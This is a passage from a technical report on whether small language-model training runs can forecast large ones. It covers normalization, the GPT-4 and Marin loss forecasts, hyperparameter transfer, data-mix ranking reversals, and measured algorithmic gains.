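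Pre-norm also has weaknesses. The main signal keeps growing as each sublayer adds to it, so later layers change it relatively little. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes this as a limit on the network's effective depth. Some developers no longer use plain pre-norm. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as open models that normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer.

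Other researchers have tried to fix post-norm. Chen and Wei of ByteDance multiply x by the number of sublayers before the addition and also normalize the sublayer's input. They report that this design, KEEL, beat pre-norm at every depth from 64 to 1,024 sublayers. In tests by Trochelmann and colleagues, KEEL had a perplexity of 20.3, slightly worse than a strong pre-norm model. Their own design, KiteNorm, reached 19.1. It shrinks each sublayer's contribution and adds a penalty to the training loss when the numbers in the signal spread too widely. Its advantage held in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

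These results show that the tiny-model experiments gave a narrow answer. They identified the better of two existing options, and researchers needed several more years to find a third that beat both. The results do not confirm the curve in which post-norm eventually won, because that curve described the original design.

The newer designs also show more clearly how small tests can mislead. HybridNorm, which combines the two placements, did well in shallower networks but failed early in the 128-layer run, just as post-norm did. A search that stopped at 48 layers could have missed this. Another method, LayerNorm Scaling, reduces the signal more in deeper layers. Trochelmann and colleagues found it better than ordinary pre-norm, while *SpanNorm* reports that it did worse and attributes this to the depth of the models, some of which had 64 layers. But *SpanNorm* used the same hyperparameters for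 both methods, whereas Trochelmann and colleagues found that LayerNorm Scaling worked best at twice the learning rate of pre-norm. The published results therefore do not show whether the disagreement is a real effect of depth or another case of poor tuning.

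## Forecasting a large run in advance: GPT-4 and later attempts

A company about to start a frontier run wants to predict the loss the run should reach, as well as rank the possible designs. Managers can use the prediction to judge whether the run is worth its price, and engineers can use it to notice when training has fallen behind. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it had forecast the loss of GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, from far smaller runs.

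### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. For the forecast of loss, the company trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, c is the irreducible loss, and a and b are constants. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any results from that run. The test text was OpenAI's own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. On the published chart GPT-4's final loss lies on the curve, though OpenAI gave no figure for the error.

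The other forecast concerned ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, averaged over a group of problems,

−log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. It fitted this to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and recorded its forecasts before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

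The formula works only for problems that every model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. That excludes anything the small models cannot do at all, which is where a new ability would appear. OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well.

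Outsiders could not repeat any of this. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size and design, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how it had built the dataset. Its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders first saw the forecasts alongside the results, and OpenAI did not publish a record of its pretraining losses until November 2026. In 2023 they learned that OpenAI had successfully extrapolated across a factor of 10,000, which was useful to know, but they did not learn how to do it themselves.

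### Carrying hyperparameters upward

Forecasting a large run from small ones assumes that the large run will be about as well tuned. Researchers can try hundreds of configurations on a small model, but a company gets only one attempt at the large one. OpenAI wrote that extensive tuning was not feasible for a run like GPT-4 and that it had developed optimization methods that behave predictably across sizes, but it did not describe those methods. Other researchers have published two approaches.

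One method is maximal update parametrization, which Yang, Hu and colleagues presented in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). It deals with width, the number of values that each layer passes to the next. A layer computes each of its values as a weighted sum of n values from the layer before. At the start the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel, and starting weights of about 1/√n keep the sum about the same size for any n. The changes made in training mostly push the sum in the same direction, so their effects add up over all n terms. With Adam, the most common optimizer, each step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the gradient's size. One step therefore changes the sum by about η × n.

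If a team makes the model ten times as wide and keeps the same learning rate, each step disturbs the network about ten times as much. The best learning rate is therefore lower in a wide model, and a rate tuned on a narrow one can make the run fail. Maximal update parametrization divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the width, n, which keeps the product of learning rate and width constant. The embedding table keeps its original rate because the network looks up one row for each token instead of summing over n values. The output layer gets smaller starting weights, about 1/n, because training soon aligns the incoming values with those weights, and the terms in each sum stop canceling. With these changes, the best base learning rate stays nearly the same as the model widens. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters, used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion,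 and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as training the large model once.

The argument about width does not cover longer training. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, added a correction for this in Delphi, its suite of models for studying scaling. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description released with one of these models, explains that the learning rate also falls in inverse proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.3. This lowers the rate about fivefold between the reference run of 2.5 billion tokens and the largest run of 628 billion.

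The Chinese company DeepSeek took the other approach in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024). It searched for the best learning rate and batch size at several small compute budgets and fitted a law to each:

best learning rate = 0.3118 × C^(−0.125)

best batch size in tokens = 0.2920 × C^0.3271

Under the scaling laws DeepSeek used for a model with 67 billion parameters, ten times the compute lowers the learning rate by 25 percent and roughly doubles the batch size. DeepSeek reported that runs with about a thousandth of the model's compute had accurately forecast its performance.

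A fitted law requires no theory and accounts for depth and training length as well as width, but it applies only to the recipe it was fitted to. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives a formula for Marin's latest model in which doubling the width lowers the learning rate by about 21 percent, whereas the rule for ordinary Adam would halve it. Marin's optimizer holds the overall size of most weight matrices fixed, so there is no reason to expect the two rules to agree. An outsider who copies a formula without its optimizer may get a badly tuned run and a forecast that fails for that reason alone.

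### Forecasts published before the result

Marin began at Stanford University in 2024 and now belongs to Open Athena, a nonprofit. The team publishes a forecast before each of its large training runs and shows the training live, so it cannot quietly drop a forecast that fails.

Its most accurate forecast was for the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP of compute, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. The team fitted a scaling law to runs with at most 1/300 of that compute and predicted the model's final loss to within 0.2 percent. An error this small is surprising, because *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that starting from different random parameters can change a model's loss by up to 4 percent. Delphi's recipe may produce losses that vary much less than that, or the team may have been a little lucky. The team trained the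 models used to check the law from several random starts, which is the right way to measure this variation.

Marin then moved to mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so compute depends on the active parameters rather than the total. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and reports that the actual loss was lower. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the difference at less than 1 percent. Dial reports that the loss of a second model, with 67 billion parameters, also came within 1 percent of its forecast.

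The next run was about 25 times as large. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, one-fortieth of a 10^26 FLOP frontier run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts, based on runs 300 times smaller. In early September, a couple of weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was matching the predictions. Pretraining finished on November 5.

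This forecast is harder to judge than the earlier ones, whatever the result. Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. Dial shows that the team changed the mix of training text and lengthened the passages the model could process. Beating the forecast would therefore be a good result for the model, but only weak evidence of how accurate the forecast was. Training the best possible model conflicted with testing a scaling law, and Marin sensibly put the model first.

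### Forecasting the whole course of a run

Engineers also want to know whether a run is on course when it is half finished. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, offer a way to forecast the entire loss curve. Earlier researchers had found that if models of different sizes all get the same number of tokens per parameter and suitable settings, their loss curves have the same shape after rescaling. Bu and colleagues, who work at Meta, combine this shape with an ordinary scaling law for the final loss:

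loss at point x = (1 − Φ(x)) × L0 + Φ(x) × final loss

Here x is the fraction of training completed, counted from the end of a short initial period. Φ(x) is the shared shape, which reaches 1 at the end of training, and L0 is a fitted constant. Every checkpoint, or saved copy, of every small model then helps to estimate the law, whereas older methods used only each model's final checkpoint. For the shapes to match, Bu and colleagues recommend making the peak learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, a rule they derive from the theory of simpler optimization problems. A run with 100 times as many steps would use a tenth of the peak rate.

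The scaling law, fitted to models with 1.18 billion to 4.16 billion parameters, forecast the loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 percent. This was a short extrapolation, since the larger model took only about three times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

Bu and colleagues' more ambitious test used MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. It trained on 50 trillion tokens, using about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 130 times the compute of the largest of the smaller models in Microsoft's ladder. Their estimate came within 0.3 percent of the final loss, but they made it after Microsoft had published the results. They also took the law for final losses from Microsoft and used three early checkpoints of the large run to fit the shape of the loss curve. The test is therefore good evidence that losses follow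 a regular curve close to the frontier, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the curve from the small runs alone.

| Forecast | Compute of the target relative to the largest run in the fit | When it was made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | at least 10,000 times | shortly after the run began | on the curve, no error given |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | at least 1,000 times | before training ended | close for five of six groups |
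| Delphi 25B, loss | 300 times | before the run | within 0.2 percent |
| Marin 535B, Paloma score | 300 times | published early in the run | on track in early September |
| Bu and colleagues, 7B loss curve | about 3 times | on data left out of the fit | within 0.5 percent |
| MAI-Base-2, final loss | about 130 times | afterwards, with three early checkpoints | within 0.3 percent |

Percentages of total loss make all these forecasts look better than they are. Microsoft's law for its ladder was

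L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^(−0.177)

For MAI-Base-2 this gives a loss of about 0.80, of which only 0.11 is reducible. An error of 0.3 percent in the total loss is therefore about 2 percent of the reducible part, equivalent to about 13 percent more or less compute. An error of 1 percent in the total would be equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much compute, or two-thirds as much. On a curve like this one, a run could therefore waste a third of its compute through some fault and still finish with a loss within 1 percent of the forecast.

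### From loss to abilities

People who pay for a frontier run care about loss mainly as a sign of what the model will be able to do. But loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and very few of those tokens depend on a particular ability such as multiplication. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) used results that other researchers had collected and found that as few as 39 percent of tasks improved reliably as loss fell. On the other tasks, performance got worse, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly as loss fell. Minor changes to the experiment, such as using a different text to measure loss, could change the pattern.

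*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It relates accuracy directly to training compute, without predicting loss first. With the number of tokens per parameter fixed, a formula with two constants described the results well for models with up to 17 billion parameters. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because fixing the ratio and training a consistent family of models removes some of the variation found in a collection of existing results. These restrictions also limit what the formula can forecast.

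Researchers have argued longest about abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones did well. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. If abilities really appear this way, small runs show no sign of them.

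Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all of them are correct. A model that gets each digit right 50 percent of the time will get about 0.1 percent of answers right, while one that gets each digit right 90 percent of the time will get about 35 percent right. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic, the jumps largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92 percent of the reported jumps in BIG-bench occurred under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that counts only the top-ranked option in a multiple-choice question.

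This is a strong argument that small models often contain a signal that the usual score hides. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast relied on such a signal, the logarithm of the pass rate, which changes smoothly even while few attempts succeed. But forecasters still have to convert a smooth measure back into the score people care about, and this can fail. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues showed part of the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the correct answer may rise steadily while that of a wrong answer also rises. The model's choice depends on both, but a forecast of the correct answer's probability covers only one.

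Marin forecasts benchmark accuracy in two steps. The team first forecasts a smooth measure for each benchmark, such as the probability the model gives to the correct choice. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating that measure to accuracy, using results from a range of other developers' open-weight models. In Delphi models below about 10^21 FLOP, accuracy stayed near chance even as the probabilities improved. That threshold is roughly eight times the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run at 20 tokens per parameter, so groups working below it have to rely on the smooth measures.

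Training data complicates any such conversion. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues compared many models in *LLMs on the Line* (2025) and found that the relation between pretraining loss and loss on particular tasks depends mainly on the training text. Changing the text shifted the relation. Models trained on the same text to the same pretraining loss did about equally well on the tasks, whatever their size, and even when their designs were as different as a transformer and Mamba, a network that processes text without attention. This supports the limit that Lourie and colleagues place on their own claims for small experiments. It also means that an outsider cannot apply the link between loss and ability in one company's models to another's, because the training data will differ.

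Pretraining also accounts for less of a finished model's ability than it did in 2023. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Later models gain much of their reasoning skill from reinforcement learning, which has to be forecast separately.

### What outsiders can forecast

Outsiders can now forecast the pretraining loss of their own large run, over a factor of about 300 in compute, if they keep the recipe and the data the same. They should probably also keep the ratio of tokens to parameters the same. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain what goes wrong when every run in the fit has the same ratio. If D = kN and the exponents a and b are nearly equal, as they often are, the usual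 formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^a)/N^a

The runs then determine only the sum in the brackets. Many combinations of A and B fit equally well, but they give different forecasts when k changes. A group could forecast a larger model very well at 20 tokens per parameter and still be badly wrong about one at 200. Varying the ratio in the small runs fixes this, but it requires more runs.

Stated margins of error can also be misleading. In simulations, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that the standard confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers extrapolate beyond the compute of their data. The usual calculation assumes that the formula is exactly right, and any error in the formula matters most far from the data.

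The compute needed to forecast a frontier run depends heavily on how far the curve can be reliably extrapolated. At Delphi's factor of 300, forecasting a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a run of about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, over three times what the largest Delphi model used. At the factor of 10,000 that OpenAI reported, the largest run needed for the forecast would take 10^22 FLOP, about as much as 80 of the 1-billion-parameter runs. A well-funded university group could afford that, but no open project has yet shown a forecast over that large a factor. Very small models may not help with the method of Bu and colleagues, who recommend at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Even the smallest run in the series would then take nearly 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

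Outsiders with enough compute could estimate the loss their own recipe would reach at frontier scale. They could not predict the loss of a particular company's next model this way, because they do not know its data or design and cannot reproduce a loss measured on the company's private text. They can make reasonable forecasts of ability on benchmarks where a smooth measure already improves in small models. They have no tested method for tasks that none of their small models can do at all, and OpenAI left such problems out of its own forecast.

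## Choosing training data: when the better mix in small models is worse in large ones

Forecasts of loss work best when the recipe and the training data stay the same from the small runs to the large one. But a company first has to decide how much of the text should be program code or mathematics, how strictly to filter web pages, and how many near-copies to remove. Researchers call the full set of these choices a data recipe and the shares of the different sources a data mix. Teams usually train a small proxy model on each candidate and pick the winner, which makes sense only if the ranking stays the same as models grow. Microsoft AI, which builds Microsoft's own models, has published a case in which the ranking changed.

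### A reversal at Microsoft

Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes how the company built a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters. While working on an earlier generation, the company prepared two pretraining mixes to find out how much the mix affects later reinforcement learning on coding and science. One was about half code, and the other gave much more weight to STEM text (science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

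In models with 5 billion active parameters, the STEM-heavy mix gave the lower loss on held-out STEM text, as intended. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix for about 20 trillion tokens, changing only the weights of the sources. The STEM-heavy mix again had the lower loss on STEM text at first, but the code-heavy mix overtook it about midway through training and finished with the lower loss. Microsoft AI plots the losses but doesn't give the gap in numbers. The chart covers only the range from 1.08 to 1.24, so the differences are fairly small.

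The "small" models that gave the wrong answer in this case were large by most standards, and few outsiders could afford to train them. Each 23-billion-parameter run took about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 5-billion-parameter runs had the same number of tokens per parameter, each took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the largest Delphi model took.

### How a good source runs out

The company looked at the losses on individual sources and found two that were the likely cause. Both had high-quality STEM content, but they also had more near-duplicates and less variety than the company's other data. They made up 11.8 percent of the STEM-heavy mix and 0.3 percent of the code-heavy one, or about 2.4 trillion and 60 billion tokens out of 20 trillion.

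The company hypothesizes that these sources helped the smaller model a great deal but were less useful at larger scale because they lacked variety. Its general account of duplication suggests how this could happen. A larger model exhausts the new information in a repetitive source sooner. Further tokens from that source then teach it little, and it may start to memorize the text, which can harm its performance in other areas.

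Near-copies are also hard to notice in a short run. If a source contains ten near-copies of every document, training on 1 percent of it will rarely include more than one copy of the same document, so the source looks varied. All ten copies appear when a model is trained on the whole source.

The 23-billion-parameter model also did better on the STEM-heavy mix early in training, before the crossover, which suggests that the length of training mattered as well as the size of the model. The evidence for the cause is still thin, because it comes from one pair of mixes and the company does not report the obvious check, a third large run without the two sources. That run would have taken another 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

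### The scaling ladder and its cost

The company now relies on a scaling ladder to catch a rank reversal before the large run. It keeps the number of tokens per active parameter the same at every size and fits a scaling law, L = f(C), to the losses of its current recipe. If a candidate reaches loss L′ with compute C′, its efficiency gain is f⁻¹(L′)/C′, the compute the current recipe would need to reach the same loss divided by the compute the candidate used. A gain of 1.3 means the current recipe would need 30 percent more compute. The trend across sizes matters more than any single gain. A candidate with gains of 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 at three increasing sizes beats the current recipe each time but will probably lose at a larger size, and a single small test would not show this decline.

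The company also shrinks the data sources so that small runs imitate the full run's repetition. If the full run will go through a source five times, a run with a hundredth of the tokens should use a hundredth of the source, so that it also goes through that portion five times. This reproduces planned repetition but can miss repetition from near-copies, because a random 1 percent sample leaves most of them out. To capture that repetition too, the sampler would have to keep groups of near-copies together.

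Most of the compute for a ladder goes to its largest model. The five smallest models in Microsoft's ladder have between 365 million and 4 billion active parameters. At 100 tokens per parameter, training all five takes about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the largest accounts for 62 percent of that. The total is about 44 times the compute of a single test with 760 million parameters, and every candidate mix needs its own ladder. Microsoft's final run used about 860 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the same five models would take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2 percent of the final pretraining run. A large company can easily supply that much compute, but most university groups cannot.

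Even the largest model in this ladder would be below the size at which the STEM-heavy mix was still ahead. Its results would have pointed to the reversal only if that lead was already shrinking at smaller sizes. The two large runs that revealed the reversal together used nearly 90% as much compute as pretraining the final model.

To choose the final mix, the company trained several thousand small models and allowed no source to repeat more than eight times. It then tested a few of the leading mixes with about 2.8 times as much compute, and the best one stayed the best. This result is reassuring, but the test was rather weak because the earlier reversal appeared over a roughly 21-fold increase in compute, if the ratio of tokens to parameters was constant.

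### When the learning rate decides the verdict

The ranking of two datasets can also flip when model size stays the same. For *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, a team from Princeton and other universities trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used collection of filtered web text, and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. DCLM gave the lower loss and the better benchmark scores at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate.

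Researchers normally train on every candidate dataset with the same settings, to make the comparison fair. But each dataset has its own best learning rate, so a test at one fixed rate partly measures how well each dataset suits that rate. A company will tune the settings again once it has chosen the data, so the useful comparison is between the lowest losses the datasets can reach after tuning.

The team explains the flip by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, then

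change in validation loss ≈ −η × (v · g) + (η²/2) × (g · Hg)

Here g is the gradient from the training data, v is the gradient of the validation loss, and H describes how the validation loss curves. The first term measures how far the training data push the model in a direction that also helps on the validation text. The second term corrects for curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate η. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the change in validation loss is −η + 100η² for dataset A and −0.9η + 50η² for dataset B. A gives the lower loss when η is below 0.002, and B gives the lower loss when η is above 0.002.

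At a very low learning rate, the curvature term almost disappears. The team therefore recommends training proxy models at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.00001 and 0.000001. The models learn much less at these rates, but only the ranking of the datasets matters. They also proved, for a simplified type of network, that sufficiently low rates preserve the ranking of two datasets once the network is wide enough.

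To test the method, the team compared 23 data recipes that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates, and tuned the larger models separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. At low rates, it was above 0.92 for three families of small models, and above 0.95 between a 125-million-parameter proxy and a 1-billion-parameter model. When the team carried forward only a few of the top recipes, using standard rates could result in a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best available.

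The method caused this failure, because the team corrected it without making the proxy models larger. But the correction would probably not have prevented Microsoft's reversal. The study's largest model had 1 billion parameters, and every run read its data only once. At a very low learning rate, the ranking depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles the validation text, and two narrow sources of good STEM text could do very well on that measure.

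### How often small models choose correctly

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often results from small models correctly predict which training data will work better in a larger one. The team, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each combination from three random starts, which produced 1,050 models and took about 820,000 hours of H100 chip time. They then tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, they checked whether the recipe that scored higher in the small models also scored higher in the 1-billion-parameter models.

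Comparing two data mixes in models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which mix would be better in larger models about 80 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. This is a good result for about one forty-fourth of the larger models' compute, but it still means about 60 wrong choices out of 300.

Not all of those errors were rank reversals. Two runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model could differ by chance, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some recipes. If two recipes are about equally good, even the large models may not show which is better. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the 80 percent that true reversals were fairly uncommon over this range. But they saw the recipes' trend lines cross frequently, and could not easily separate true reversals from chance variation.

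DataDecide also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes, and none chose better than a single small size with the same compute. This is probably only weak evidence against Microsoft's ladder, which also uses several sizes, because DataDecide's runs were much shorter. None trained on more than about 100 billion tokens, a two-hundredth of the length of Microsoft's runs, so a good source was much less likely to run out. When the target uses only about 40 times the compute of the test, errors in the fitted curves may well do more harm than changes in which mix is better. A ladder is probably more useful before a very long run.

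Another limitation of the 80 percent figure is that, at each size, the team trained all 25 recipes with the same hyperparameters, so some recipes may have performed better because they suited those settings.

### Benchmarks that work at small size

How well a small model can guide the choice also depends on the benchmark. In *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the same institute studied 30 benchmarks and defined two quantities:

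signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoints / their mean

A benchmark's signal is how widely it separates models trained on different data. Its noise is how much one model's score changes between checkpoints near the end of training. Neither alone was a good guide to the share of pairs that small models ranked correctly, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with that share.

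Changing the scoring method often raised this ratio. Heineman and colleagues calculated bits per byte instead of counting correct answers. Bits per byte measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length. The table gives the percentage of data recipe pairs for which models with 150 million parameters and models with 1 billion agreed on which recipe was better.

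| Benchmark | Subject | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | school science | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag | likely endings of short passages | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| SocialIQA | everyday social situations | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| HumanEval | short programs | 74.3 | 95.7 |
| Minerva MATH | harder mathematics | 51.0 | 90.0 |
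| GSM8K | mathematical word problems | 46.0 | 76.7 |

With the usual score, the small models did no better than guessing on the two mathematics benchmarks, because they solved so few problems that their scores were mostly luck.

The gains on mathematics are less useful than they look, because the comparison uses the same measure at both sizes. The small models predicted which large model would give the correct solutions a higher probability, but not necessarily which would solve more problems. When Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict which large model would solve more mathematics problems, their predictions stayed near chance whichever measure they used in the small models. For code, predictions based on the small models' probabilities were right about 80 percent of the time.

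Two changes that take less compute also helped. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, in both the small and the large models, raised the share of correct choices on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratio raised the share on MMLU by 2.6 points. Errors that disappear after such changes came from measurement, since the small models already contained the information needed to choose correctly.

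### Why data is harder than design

A single loss was enough to compare pre-norm with post-norm, but models trained on different data can have the same loss and different abilities. Adding code to the mix, for example, tends to improve the loss on code and worsen it on something else.

Microsoft AI trained models of three sizes on each of 61 data mixes, 183 models in all. Among the best mixes, a lower loss on code came with a higher loss on web text, so the company had to decide what it cared about in order to choose one. Its overall score gives coding 50 percent of the weight, mathematics 17.5 percent, the other STEM subjects together 17.5 percent, general knowledge 10 percent and multilingual text 5 percent. The score combines nearly 40 test sets, many of them private. A company with other priorities could rank the same mixes differently, so an outsider trying to recover a lab's best mix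 would also need to know the lab's priorities.

Even a well-chosen set of losses is only an indirect measure of how well the finished model will perform. Running the later training stages on every candidate mix would take too much compute, and Microsoft AI calls finding the measures that best predict later performance an open challenge. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) needed more than 200 validation losses to predict accuracy well on 14 benchmarks.

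### When the best mix depends on size

Some differences between small and large models remain even with good tuning and measurement. Li, Gu and Zhang trained models of three sizes on the same mix of mathematical and factual text. Going from the small model to the large one improved the loss about 2.4 times as much on mathematics, and 4.3 times as much on factual knowledge, as going from the small model to the medium one. The extra size of the largest model therefore helped much more with facts.

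Their formula shows why this changes the best mix. In slightly simplified form it is

L = C + the sum, over kinds of content, of K / (s^α × M^β)

where s is the share of the mix that carries one kind of content, M is the size of the model, and C is a constant. K, α and β can differ for each kind of content. If β were the same for all of them, a larger model would shrink every term by the same factor, and the best mix would not depend on size. When the values differ, the terms that shrink slowly make up more of the remaining loss in a large model, and the best mix moves toward that content.

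This is a real effect of size, but small models can help predict it if the formula includes model size. The three researchers fitted their formula to models with up to 150 million active parameters, then used it to choose a mix for one with 1.2 billion. Benchmark performance improved by up to 3 percent over earlier methods, and the search took half as much compute. The models were in mid-training, a later stage of training that uses smaller amounts of better text.

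The shift may not matter much over modest differences in model size. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used to mix the training data for Olmo 3, a family of open models. In its experiments, the ranking of mixes from proxy models with 15 million parameters or more was nearly the same as the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters. RegMix, an earlier method, had recommended 1-million-parameter proxies, but its published code turned out to train models closer to 15 million. *Olmix* recommends at least 75 proxy runs for 24 topics. Those runs would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP at the paper's chosen proxy size of 30 million parameters, a third of the compute for one 1-billion-parameter run at 20 tokens per parameter.

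*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that proxies with 2 billion parameters led to worse mixes than proxies with 8 billion on the same total budget, even though that budget allows fewer of the larger ones. This may not contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because they judged their mixes only by bits per byte in 1-billion-parameter models.

Chen and colleagues deal with repetition by calculation. They search for the mix with the best predicted score, under the condition that for each source

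share of the mix ≤ k × N/R

where N is the number of tokens in the source, R is the number of tokens in the full run, and k is the most times the source may repeat. With k = 4, a source of 100 billion tokens can supply at most 2 percent of a 20-trillion-token run. Outsiders can apply this limit to the results of tiny runs without training anything large.

The formula treats near-copies as new text. If a source contains ten near-copies of each document, the appropriate limit is about ten times lower. Researchers who had counted the near-copies in Microsoft's two STEM sources might therefore have foreseen part of the reversal. But the sources also lacked variety, and counting copies cannot show how soon a large model stops learning from text that has no near-copies but little variety. Researchers probably have to train larger models for longer to find that out.

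## Which algorithms gain from scale: the LSTM and the transformer

How much a better algorithm helps can depend on the size of the run, just as the best data mix can. Researchers measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new one needs. Microsoft AI calculates the same ratio in its scaling ladder.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the largest algorithmic gain of the past decade grew steadily with the size of training runs, though people often quote such gains as fixed numbers. The team wanted to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared hundreds of published language models and concluded that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It was unclear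 which inventions could account for a gain that large.

### Adding up the small improvements

The team began with ablations, which swap one component of a model for an alternative to see how much it contributes. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, so these models were very weak.

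| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each sublayer | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization formula | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
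| Newer learning rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

Multiplying these figures overstates what the components achieve together. Gundlach and colleagues built a transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning rate schedule. The separate results implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the curves fitted to the two models showed that it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The team suggests that components suit one another, so an old component may work worse in a modern network than in its original one. Outsiders who estimate a company's progress by combining the gains from published techniques will therefore probably overestimate it.

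The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design it replaced. Published estimates put the further gains at a factor of about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

### Two designs with different slopes

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time. It stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates at each step. A transformer can use attention to access any earlier token in the passage directly.

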